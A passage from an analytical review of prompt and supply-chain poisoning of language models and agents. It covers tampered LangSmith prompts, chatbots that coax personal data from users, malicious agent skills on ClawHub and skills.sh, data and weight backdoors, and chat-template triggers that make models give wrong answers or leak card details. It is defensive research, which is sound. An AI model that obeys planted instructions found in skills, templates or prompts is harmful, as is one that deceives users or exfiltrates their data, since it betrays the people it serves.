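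Prompts that an organisation wrote itself can also be compromised. The advisory describes an attacker who steals the organisation's LangSmith key or takes over a team member's account. The attacker can then save a malicious version of an in-house prompt, which the application will load as usual. *System Prompt Poisoning* includes this among its active routes. The attacker doesn't need to attract users, because the application already has them.

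Miggo Security found a separate flaw, CVE-2026-25750, that could have let an attacker take over a logged-in user's LangSmith account if the user opened a malicious website or clicked a malicious link. LangChain fixed its cloud service in December 2025, two weeks after Miggo's report, and released a patch five days later for customers who host LangSmith themselves. Miggo's finding does not show that anyone used the flaw to alter a prompt.

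The advisory leaves this risk to the customer, who has to protect the keys, control who can edit prompts and review changes before they reach users. LangChain recommends requesting a specific commit for prompts from outside the company, but this makes just as much sense for a company's own prompts, because an application tied to an approved version should keep using it even if a thief saves a new one.

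## Chatbots that collect personal data, and a survey of chatbot stores

The two LangSmith flaws could have exposed whatever users typed. A chatbot can also ask users for the information an attacker wants. For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues built such chatbots and had people talk to them, so their experiment gives direct evidence of how users respond to a malicious system prompt.

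### An attacker who writes only the prompt

The attacker in this threat model writes a system prompt that tells an existing model to gather personal information during ordinary conversation. The attacker needs little technical skill and can publish the chatbot on a site such as the GPT Store, FlowGPT or Poe.

Unlike History Tutor, this chatbot misbehaves with everyone. It brings up the subject itself, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a user to ask a target question, and *a* in the first section's formula is close to 1.

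History Tutor does its damage wherever somebody runs it, but a prompt that collects personal data helps the attacker only if the answers reach him. If someone copied one of these prompts from a repository into her own ChatGPT account, her replies would go to OpenAI, not the attacker. Zhan and colleagues had the conversations because they ran the chatbots on their university's computers. A real attacker could also host his own chatbot, or use Actions, a GPT Store feature that connects a custom GPT to an outside service. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found such connections in 109 of a sample of 500 GPTs.

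### Three ways of asking

The models refused a bare instruction to ask users for personal information, so the researchers gave each model a role in which such questions made sense. They compared three strategies. The direct chatbot asked openly at every turn. The user-benefit chatbot first answered the user, then requested personal information. The reciprocal chatbot also answered first, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. A benign chatbot with an ordinary prompt served as the baseline.

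The researchers combined the four prompts with three open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B) to make 12 chatbots. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to one chatbot. They excluded those who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout the survey, which left 502 people, with 40 to 45 per chatbot.

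Participants chatted about anything they liked and then rated the chatbot for risk and trust. A program counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, and its results mostly matched those of a researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand.

### More answers or truer ones

Users told the benign chatbot almost nothing about themselves, and they told each of the three malicious chatbots significantly more. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal chatbot collected significantly less than either. Zhan and colleagues plot the amounts but don't state averages, so the size of these gaps is hard to judge.

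Their abstract nevertheless calls social strategies such as reciprocity the most effective. The argument is that people were more honest with the reciprocal chatbot. Users of the direct and user-benefit chatbots were more likely to report giving false or incomplete information, and some gave it openly ("you can call me Knight for now"). The researchers compared a sample of conversations with details participants had already given Prolific and confirmed 40 cases of false information: 33 with the direct and user-benefit chatbots, four with the reciprocal chatbot and three with the benign one.

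The benign chatbot's figure is a poor baseline because that chatbot seldom asked for personal data and its users had little to lie about. Comparing the three malicious chatbots is fairer, since they asked about equally often. But the paper doesn't estimate how many true pieces of information each strategy collected per conversation. The direct chatbot could still have collected the most, even though its users lied more.

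Participants judged the direct and user-benefit chatbots riskier than the other two and thought they asked for too much. They saw the reciprocal chatbot as the least risky of the three malicious ones, and their trust ratings for it did not differ significantly from those for the benign chatbot. The researchers chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a small difference in trust. People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. One person said it felt like an interrogation. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few people found its stories inauthentic, and one told it that an AI had no need for the information.

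Suspicion only partly protected users. The chatbots that people considered riskiest also collected the most personal data, so many users noticed the problem and answered anyway. The History Tutor attack, by contrast, fails when a student recognises a false answer.

Llama 3 70B extracted significantly more personal data than the smaller models. Mistral usually asked for personal information in the first two or three exchanges, then gradually shifted to only answering questions. This fits the earlier results on custom GPTs, where stronger models generally followed planted rules more faithfully.

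People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. The count gives a liking for football the same weight as a medical diagnosis, so it doesn't measure how much harm an attacker could do with the information.

### A chatbot compared with a form

Part of the effect might occur because people will share personal details with any service that asks. To check this, Zhan and colleagues offered 50 new participants an optional form that promised a more personalised chat. Only 12 entered anything, and the three who completed every field all gave false information. In the main experiment, 39 of the 40 people who used the user-benefit chatbot on Llama 3 70B disclosed something, as did 40 of the 43 who used the reciprocal version.

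The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage over the form. It uses the two chatbots that had collected the most data, and the form had a button that let people continue without filling it in. It also sets two different measures side by side: the 6% of people who completed the whole form and the more than 80% of questions that chatbot users answered. The gap between 24% and over 90% is still large. The conversational format alone cannot explain it, because people who talked to the benign chatbot revealed very little.

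### Ethical safeguards and their cost

The university's ethics board approved the study. The researchers first told participants only that it was about their experience with a chatbot, since knowing the real purpose would have changed what they disclosed. Afterwards, the researchers explained the purpose and let people withdraw their data without penalty. They encrypted the conversations and kept them on university computers. Participants had consented to the release of anonymised versions, but the researchers decided not to publish them because a detailed career history can identify someone even without a name.

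These precautions ruled out commercial models, because using them would have sent participants' data to another company. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same system prompts with invented user messages, and its responses were similar to those of the models they chose. But no participant talked to GPT-4o, and newer models may refuse more often.

The participants also differed from typical victims. They were experienced, paid survey-takers who used the chatbot only once and may have trusted it because they trusted the researchers. Because they didn't choose it from a store, the experiment measures what happens once a person is talking to a malicious chatbot, but not how many people would start talking to one.

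### A survey of six stores

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, looked at what the stores contain. Over five months they collected data on 786,036 custom chatbots, which they call apps, and sorted the problematic ones into three classes:

| Class | What put an app in it | Apps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive potential | Its description did not match its instructions, or it collected sensitive data that its privacy policy did not cover | 16,376 |
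| Malicious intent | A language model and a word list both found harmful content in its instructions | 15,996 |
| Backdoors | It fulfilled plain requests for things such as malware or phishing emails | 616 |

The classes overlap, so adding them up would count some apps more than once.

The name of the last class changed between versions of the paper. In July 2024, Hou and colleagues called it "exploitable vulnerabilities", a term they said typically refers to well-intentioned apps with security flaws. A later version calls it "backdoors" and defines these as weaknesses that the developer built in on purpose. The number stayed at 616 and the tests are essentially the same, so the new label does not reflect new evidence about the developers' intentions. These "backdoors" also do not involve a hidden trigger.

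The later version checks more descriptions (44,549 instead of 42,892) and finds more misleading ones (15,414 instead of 15,146). The total for abusive potential remains 16,376, which looks like an oversight.

### Apps that harm their own users

Few of these apps clearly work against the people who use them. When one of the 616 apps writes a phishing email, it does what its user asked, and the victim is the person who receives the email. The paper also reports no test of the same requests on the underlying models without an app, so some of the 616 may be no more dangerous than those models.

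The malicious-intent class consists largely of apps with sexual, violent or profane content. The words that most often put apps in this class include "violent", "intimate" and "explicit", but also "love" and "power". FlowGPT, which supplied 13,562 of the 15,996 apps, lets developers publish adult content if they label it. A user who chooses an erotic role-play app and gets erotic role-play has not been deceived. According to the abstract, these apps "generated" harmful content, but the researchers identified them from their instructions, not their replies.

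The abusive class resembles the attack more closely, particularly the 1,366 apps that collected sensitive data that their privacy policies did not cover. But the evidence for these is indirect, because it comes from a program that compared each policy with the data fields in the app's connection to an outside service. The connection with the most suspicious fields belongs to the US National Park Service, and two of those fields are latitude and longitude, which probably give the parks' locations.

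Mismatched descriptions often result from carelessness, as with an app called "Book Summary" whose only instruction was "hello". Others look deliberate. One FlowGPT app was described as "the most secure AI source", but its instructions contained code for spreading viruses. The developer may have been hiding the code from FlowGPT's moderators rather than from users, though.

The surveyed apps most similar to Zhan and colleagues' chatbots may be the 145 that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 for harmful content involving personal information. More than 6,000 apps scored that high for sexual content. The paper does not describe what the 145 apps did with the information, so the survey can't be used to count apps that harm their own users.

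### The instructions that researchers could not read

The survey is also much smaller than its headline number suggests, because Hou and colleagues obtained instructions for only 7% of the apps:

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with readable instructions | Share of readable apps classed as malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.19% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
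| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.28% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.32% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | unknown |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.78% |

The overall rate of 28% mostly reflects FlowGPT, and without that store it would be under 8%. The Character.AI figure is also inflated, because the researchers found those apps by searching for words from their list of harmful terms.

On FlowGPT, developers decide whether to show their instructions. Someone with a harmful rule to hide would normally keep them private, so the apps with public instructions may be less harmful than the rest. Even public instructions could contain harmful content that the detectors miss. A History Tutor with one false sentence about an election could easily pass both detectors, because they look for offensive or forbidden subject matter and don't check facts.

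The missing instructions also weaken one of the survey's conclusions. Hou and colleagues found 4,264 apps whose developers listed web domains that security tools considered malicious or suspicious. Only 106 of these apps (2.49%) showed malicious intent, so the paper concludes that a developer's domain is an unreliable warning sign. But nearly all the domains came from the GPT Store, where the researchers could read the instructions of about 3.5% of apps. If that rate applied here, they read the instructions of about 150 of the 4,264 apps. The 106 would be most of those, and a bad domain could be quite a good warning sign.

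### What the stores did

Hou and colleagues reported 2,587 apps to the GPT Store, and 1,643 of them had disappeared by the time they submitted the later version of their paper. This suggests that OpenAI acts on outside reports, although some developers may have taken down their own apps. Earlier, during the five months of data collection, 5,462 apps had disappeared from the stores, and the researchers attribute only 132 of those removals to policy violations.

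The researchers also tested whether the stores would accept a disguised app. They published a task manager on the GPT Store and a note-taking tool on FlowGPT. Each looked ordinary but gave the addresses of phishing sites to anyone who typed a particular request. The researchers deleted both apps after the experiment. The apps were built to serve criminals rather than deceive ordinary users, but both stores allowed them to be made public despite their hidden conditional behaviour.

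Newer surveys mostly cover OpenAI's store. *GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months and identified 2,051 cases of misuse in ten forbidden scenarios. That figure measures rule-breaking, which again differs from harm to users. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) is more relevant to data collection. In a sample of 10,000 GPTs, it identified eight that collected personal data their stated function didn't need, so by that measure such apps seem rare.

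Outsiders also have trouble testing chatbots in bulk. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* reports that OpenAI's measures against automated data collection block standard browser tools. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found 6,233 medical GPTs but tested only 1,500. Testing them all at about 100 prompts every three hours would have taken over a year.

A store doesn't face these limits with chatbots it hosts. Zhan and colleagues' chatbots would also be much easier to catch than History Tutor. They ask almost everyone for personal details, so a few trial conversations would often be enough. The store would still have to tell a chatbot that steals data from a careers adviser with good reason to ask about someone's job. User complaints would help mainly against the blunter chatbots, because people who talked to the reciprocal one were generally happy with it.

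## Malicious instruction files in registries of agent skills

The chatbots in the last section could only talk to people. An AI agent can also read files, run commands and send data over the internet on its user's behalf. People extend their agents with skills, which are shared folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. Attackers have planted malicious instructions in public skills on a large scale, so skill registries provide the clearest evidence of this kind of attack outside the laboratory.

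### How a skill enters an agent's context

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the agent skill format. The core of a skill is a text file, SKILL.md, that explains in ordinary language how to do something, such as edit a presentation. According to Zavodchik, a security researcher at Akamai, the agent starts with only a short description of each installed skill and loads the full text when a task needs it. This saves room in the model's context (the text the model can consider at once).

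If History Tutor were a skill, the agent would see one line about it in every conversation and load the rest when a student asked about Rome. It would then work much like a shared system prompt. A stranger wrote the text, the user adopted it because of its description, and the model treats it as instructions. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* that agents load this text without verifying its content.

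A skill has somewhat less authority than a system prompt. The Hacker News (2026) puts it at roughly the level of a user's message, like a shared prompt pasted into a chat window.

The bigger difference is that a skill can make an agent take actions. It can include scripts, and the agent follows its instructions with whatever permissions the user has granted. Qu and colleagues separate attacks that corrupt a model's written output from attacks that make an agent write files, run commands or contact other computers. The kind of sentence that could mislead a user if placed in an ordinary chatbot's prompt can, in a skill, make the agent send the user's documents to a stranger.

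That power also makes the attacks easier to prove. A skill that steals passwords has to send them somewhere, and investigators can trace the address, whereas a wrong answer caused by a malicious prompt looks like any other mistake by a model. A YouTube summariser that installs a password stealer also has no innocent explanation. By comparison, nobody has found evidence that attackers used the LangSmith flaws, and most of the problem apps in chatbot stores did what their users wanted.

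The registries are also large and easy to publish in. Qu and colleagues cite one marketplace, SkillsMP, which has more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review.

### ClawHub: fake prerequisites

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and classified 341 as malicious. Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw bot in the audit and validated every finding himself. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to what appears to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

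The attackers uploaded skills that sounded useful, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters. They also registered misspellings of ClawHub's name. The documentation looked professional, but its prerequisites section listed another program to install first. On Windows, this program was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month.

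The victim therefore saw an ordinary installation step. Koi describes the user carrying it out, whereas The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes skills that instructed the agent to download and run files. If the agent ran the installer, the planted text controlled the model, but if the user ran it, this was an old trick that would have worked on any download page, and the model played no real part. The same text could lead the user or the agent to run the installer, depending on how much the user let the agent do on its own.

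ClawHub seems to have done very little checking of skills before publishing them. Coinlive, reporting on an alert from the blockchain security company SlowMist, blames the lack of strict review. Koi gave ClawHub the full list of malicious skills for removal. OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. The project then began screening uploads with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service.

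The figure of 341 comes from Koi. Koi's counts for individual types of skill add up to 345, more than its total for the whole campaign, so the breakdown is only approximate. But the campaign itself is well established. OpenSourceMalware reported 386 malicious skills from a group published between January 31 and February 2, and these skills used a server address that also appears in Koi's report.

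Coinlive reports that SlowMist's alert covered 472 malicious skills "and related" indicators, so the 472 may not all have been skills. In the same article, Coinlive puts the number of malicious skills identified at 341, which makes it unclear whether SlowMist's alert is a second, higher count.

Screening did not end the problem. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that its scanners had not blocked. Two used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and one of those had received a "Pass" verdict. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. (Palo Alto lists Koi's software among its own products, so Unit 42 is not a fully independent check on Koi's work.)

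### skills.sh: clean copies that changed later

In the second case, the attacker let the skills gain users before making them malicious. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On July 2, 2026, someone using the name Karli copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a nearly identical name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, and skills.sh was listing them by July 5.

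Karli left the text of the skills unchanged until July 11, then added a setup guide. The guide presented Karli's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and included instructions for agents to download and run a program from Karli's server. The program collected keys and passwords for cloud accounts, code repositories and databases.

Anyone who inspected the skills in the first week would have found benign text. LangSmith's hub also allowed this kind of switch, but in this case a real attacker made it.

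The victim saw a familiar product name, a rising install count and a place on the registry's trending list. Zenity Labs mentions no check by skills.sh that would have caught the change. The malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. Karli also published two packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, but people spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

Zenity Labs noticed the malicious skills on August 1. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and the code within 12 hours of hearing from the researchers. Copies already on users' computers remained, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* stresses that users had to delete these themselves.

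By then, the registry's install counters for this family of skills added up to more than 1.7 million. That total overstates the number of users because the skills referred to one another, so one person could install more than one. Several skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so if most people installed the whole family, the number of users would be closer to 300,000, and repeated installs would lower it further. The theft also required another step after installation, such as the agent following the setup guide.

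The counter is Vercel's, and Zenity Labs says it does not know how many unique victims there were. An attacker has a reason to inflate a number that makes a skill trend, but no evidence shows whether Karli did. Outside sources support other parts of the account. Archived copies of the site show the skills trending in July, and Amazon's security scanner and an independent researcher were among those who reported Karli's Python packages as malicious.

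### AIR's harmless test

In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a skill called brand-landingpage to see how far it would get. AIR presented it as a way to build a web page from a short interview about the user's brand. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined AIR's report and the traces the test left on GitHub.

The skill's text contained no malicious code. It sent the agent to an outside page for instructions on installing Stitch, a Google design tool, and told the agent to trust that page and handle the installation without bothering the user. The page's address looked like Stitch's own, but AIR controlled it. After the skill passed its checks, AIR replaced the page's contents with a version that collected only the user's email address.

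AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, where it passed a review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR ran the skill through several security scanners, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that all of them marked it safe. A user would have seen competent instructions in a well-regarded collection. AIR also promoted the skill with an Instagram ad.

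Hoppe confirmed that the file, the request to add it and the review all exist. The file was still available on September 23, three months after AIR publicly described the test.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. An outsider would need AIR's server records to check this figure, and AIR benefits from a large number because it sells security products. The test is more convincing as evidence that review failed than as evidence of the skill's reach, because anyone can read the file that passed review.

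A request to hand over an email address is also mild, and an agent might refuse a more clearly harmful one. Qu and colleagues tested this with 1,070 malicious skills of their own, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Openly harmful instructions never succeeded against the best-defended combination of agent and model. When the researchers blended the harmful step into the skill's ordinary documentation, it succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time, depending on the combination.

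These defences might do little against History Tutor, because they stop an agent from taking dangerous actions, and naming the wrong election winner doesn't look dangerous.

### How common malicious skills are

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, covers 35,878 skills that people or partner services had submitted to it. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them as malicious. A much lower rate comes from the antivirus company ESET, whose findings appear in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). The table compares these with Koi's audit and its later update:

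| Source of the count | Skills examined | Classed as malicious | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16, 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| VirusTotal, October 2026 | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% |

All four counts come from security companies, and they don't form a trend because their samples differ. Koi audited one small marketplace while a single campaign was flooding it. ESET examined a far larger pool. VirusTotal's sample consists of the skills it receives, and people are more likely to submit ones that worry them. The risk from a randomly chosen skill is probably closer to ESET's rate, though popular skills may carry a different risk.

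Definitions also vary. ESET classed about 25,000 more skills as suspicious but not malicious. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of the skill ecosystem, found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, but an issue can be an honest author's mistake. It also reported that at least eight skills manually confirmed as malicious were still public on ClawHub at publication.

In the newest academic measurement, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested scanners on 1,613 real malicious skills and found that scanners that check a skill at installation miss many disguised ones, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*.

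The same team built a tool that runs each skill in an isolated environment and monitors the agent's actions. It detected 87% of the real malicious skills and took about two and a half minutes per skill. The tool checks for actions such as reading a password file and sending the contents elsewhere. A skill that only gave a false answer would do neither, so a tool like this would probably not flag History Tutor.

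### Mostly theft, rarely false answers

VirusTotal reports that 62% of the malicious skills, about 4,100, contained only plain-language instructions and no malicious code. Most of the examples it gives tell the agent to do something with its tools. One skill for writing sales emails, for instance, told the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The attacker wrote no program in these cases, but the harm comes from the agent's actions, so the 4,100 figure is not a count of text-only prompt poisoning.

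A poisoned system prompt for an ordinary chatbot has no tools to misuse, and deleting it stops it from affecting new conversations. A skill's effects can last longer. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what an agent does the next time it starts. If a skill saves instructions to the agent's memory, they can keep working after the user removes the skill.

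Some of the evidence does apply to shared prompts. VirusTotal found that the instruction was hidden from someone viewing the file in only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills. In most of the others, a reader could have seen it, although it might have looked routine. So an explicit malicious instruction can spread even when it is visible, presumably because many people install a skill without reading it. The teacher who installs History Tutor could also do so without reading it.

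Unit 42 found a similar emphasis on theft in a separate study that compared what skills claimed to do with what they did. It attributed 81.1% of the classified mismatches to developer oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. Data theft and espionage accounted for 60% of the hostile mismatches. This method could easily overlook false answers, because a skill that claims to answer history questions still does what it claims when it gets one wrong.

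Theft probably dominates because an attacker can profit from a stolen wallet the same day, while a false belief about an election is valuable only to someone who wants to spread it. Slanted advice can also make money, and one of the five skills Unit 42 found on ClawHub used it.

The money-radar skill offered financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and always to use the referral links in that list. The publisher earned commission from the links and could change the recommended products at any time, while users would have seen what looked like expert advice.

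This skill is closer to History Tutor than a password stealer is, because the attacker profits from what the model tells the user. But it affected every financial recommendation, not just answers to a narrow target question. It also depended on a live server, and a careful reader could have found the instruction about links in the skill's text. Unit 42 does not show that the recommended products were worse than the alternatives. Honest comparison websites also use referral links, though they usually disclose them.

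### The closest match to a conditional prompt

One skill in VirusTotal's October data looks up health statistics from the World Health Organization and contains a concealed instruction to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the real figure is. The instruction affects only that statistic and, as VirusTotal describes it, doesn't steal anything or run any code. This is conditional poisoning by an explicit rule, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested with the trigger "cf", except that here an ordinary question sets it off.

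VirusTotal does not identify the skill's author or say whether anyone used it. The skill might be a test, as some of the other concealed samples were. Zero is also a poor choice of false figure, because anyone who knows that Nigeria has malaria would notice the error, though it might go unnoticed if a program copied the figure into a report automatically.

This sample shows that somebody has written a conditional, text-only instruction and packaged it as a skill, but it does not establish public use. None of these companies reports finding a covert prompt like PARASITE's, in a skill registry or anywhere else. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the investigations began mostly with malware, stolen credentials and hostile servers, and a covert prompt that causes a model to give one wrong answer involves none of these.

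## How a poisoned prompt differs from poisoned weights or training data

An attacker who wants a model to name the wrong election winner can poison its prompt, its training data or its weights. Data poisoning means planting false text in the data that a company trains its model on. Weight poisoning means changing the learned parameters of a finished model and passing it on. Both put the fault inside the model, so finding and removing it takes different methods from those that work on a shared prompt.

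### Data poisoning with 250 documents

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this collection, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

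The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They tested training data containing 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. Each one started with an ordinary passage, continued with a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and ended with several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the connection would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

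The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, or roughly one document in 620,000 if clean and poisoned documents were about the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

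A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a nonsense word is probably among the easiest to plant, because nothing else in the training text contradicts it. An attacker who wanted a false answer about the 2020 election would have to outweigh a vast number of pages that name the right winner, so 250 documents might be far too few. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

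The researchers also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's output from English to German.

The documents are easy to write, but Anthropic points out that attackers mainly struggle to get the pages they control into a company's training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer.

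### Weight poisoning and sleeper agents

In weight poisoning, the attacker trains a backdoor into the model. *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model provider who does this before supplying the model to another company. That company fine-tunes the model, adds its own system prompt and releases a product. Someone who knows the trigger, perhaps from an underground market, can then make the model ignore the company's prompt and safety rules.

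The trigger is a set of words in an exact order. Five words can appear in 120 orders, and the model must respond to only one of them. The attacker can therefore use common words, because other users are unlikely to type them all in that order. Training the model to ignore every wrong order quickly becomes impractical as the trigger gets longer, so the researchers developed a sampling method that needs far fewer cases. They report success rates and ordinary accuracy of up to 100% across eight models, though a typical attack may have done worse, and say the attack withstood six defences.

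This attack reverses the roles in the History Tutor story. The system prompt contains the company's legitimate instructions, and the user is the attacker.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is an older study of hidden behaviour in weights. Its subtitle refers to deceptive models that "persist through safety training". According to Souly and colleagues, the study found that backdoors are more likely to persist in larger models, though it did not plant them during the initial training. The abstract of *SPECTRE* also calls a poisoned prompt a "sleeper agent". A model with either a poisoned prompt or backdoored weights seems normal until the right input arrives. But safety training may weaken a backdoor in the weights, whereas a user adds a shared prompt after training is over.

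### Poisoned chat templates

A chat template sits between the prompt and the weights. This small program comes with an open model and turns the application's list of labeled messages into the single text the model reads. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, packs the template and the weights into one file. Model makers usually publish full-size weights and leave the compression to volunteers, so people often download these files from strangers.

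*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker downloads a legitimate model file, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and republishes it with the weights unchanged. When the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the template inserts the attacker's instruction ahead of the system prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template.

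A shared prompt can't hide a rule this well. In the custom GPT experiments, the "cf" rule was always in the prompt and could affect any answer. Here, the model doesn't receive the rule until the trigger appears, so the rule can't make benign answers worse. A History Tutor built this way would answer questions about Rome as well as one without the rule.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from seven families including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, and the trigger was "please answer precisely". With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The errors were believable; Llama 3.1 8B, for example, attributed *1984* to Aldous Huxley.

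Larger models were generally more vulnerable. Accuracy under attack fell from 19% for the smallest Llama model to 0.2% for the largest, and from 17% to 2% across the Qwen2.5 models. This fits the earlier finding that better instruction-following makes a planted rule more effective, although Fogel and colleagues say they did not establish the cause. Qwen3-4B was an exception and still answered 68% of the questions correctly.

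The paper describes the scoring as exact match. That can't be quite right, because the models answered in full sentences and the reference answers are short phrases. Still, a drop from 90% to 15% is too large for a minor scoring problem to explain.

In another test, the template contained an instruction to include the attacker's web address in answers. Models included it 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the page's code and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger. The abstract's claim of success rates above 80% fits only the first two versions.

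The researchers also ran AI agents on poisoned models. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time on two models but only 19% on Qwen3-8B, which generates written reasoning before acting.

Most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B failed because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, so its lower rate doesn't show that it recognised the attack. In every successful attack, its written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority, which suggests that reading the reasoning could be a way to catch the attack. The result also fills part of a gap left by the custom GPT experiments, which had not tried a triggered rule on a reasoning model.

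### How the platforms responded

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face and report that the files passed all of the site's automated security scans. Those scans look for malware and unsafe code, and a template that only inserts a sentence contains neither. The researchers later removed the files.

The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later, the company decided it was not a vulnerability and described it as a matter of how the site displays templates. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers wrote the paper.

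Pillar Security, where Fogel and Cohen work, says an attacker can make a repository show a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a poisoned one. Even a careful user could inspect the wrong template. LM Studio's position would be easier to defend for a shared prompt, because the user can read all of it before pasting it. But many people who download a model file probably don't know that it contains a template.

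There is little sign that attackers use this method. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a post on the software company Splunk's site, Hodgkinson examined about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. He narrowed their templates down to about 50 worth inspecting, found nothing malicious and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face in April, so his conclusion depends on which differences between templates he dismissed as unimportant.

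By contrast, *Canary*, an anonymous audit of 185,000 models, lists 24 malicious templates. Twenty try to run code on the user's computer, and four change the model's answers. The only answer-changing template it quotes comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may be an experiment. Even if all four are real attacks, that is about one model in 46,000.

### Altering the answer after the model has finished

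*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack through the wrapper, the code that prepares a model's input and formats its output. The attacker publishes a wrapper containing a hidden marker, along with a settings file containing matching codes. When the marker and codes match, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. A scanner that examines each file separately might miss the connection.

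This is weak evidence about poisoned prompts. The model can answer correctly before ordinary code alters the text, so testing the attack with fifteen models adds little evidence. The wrapper checks only the two files and a secret key, so the attack doesn't depend on what the user asks.

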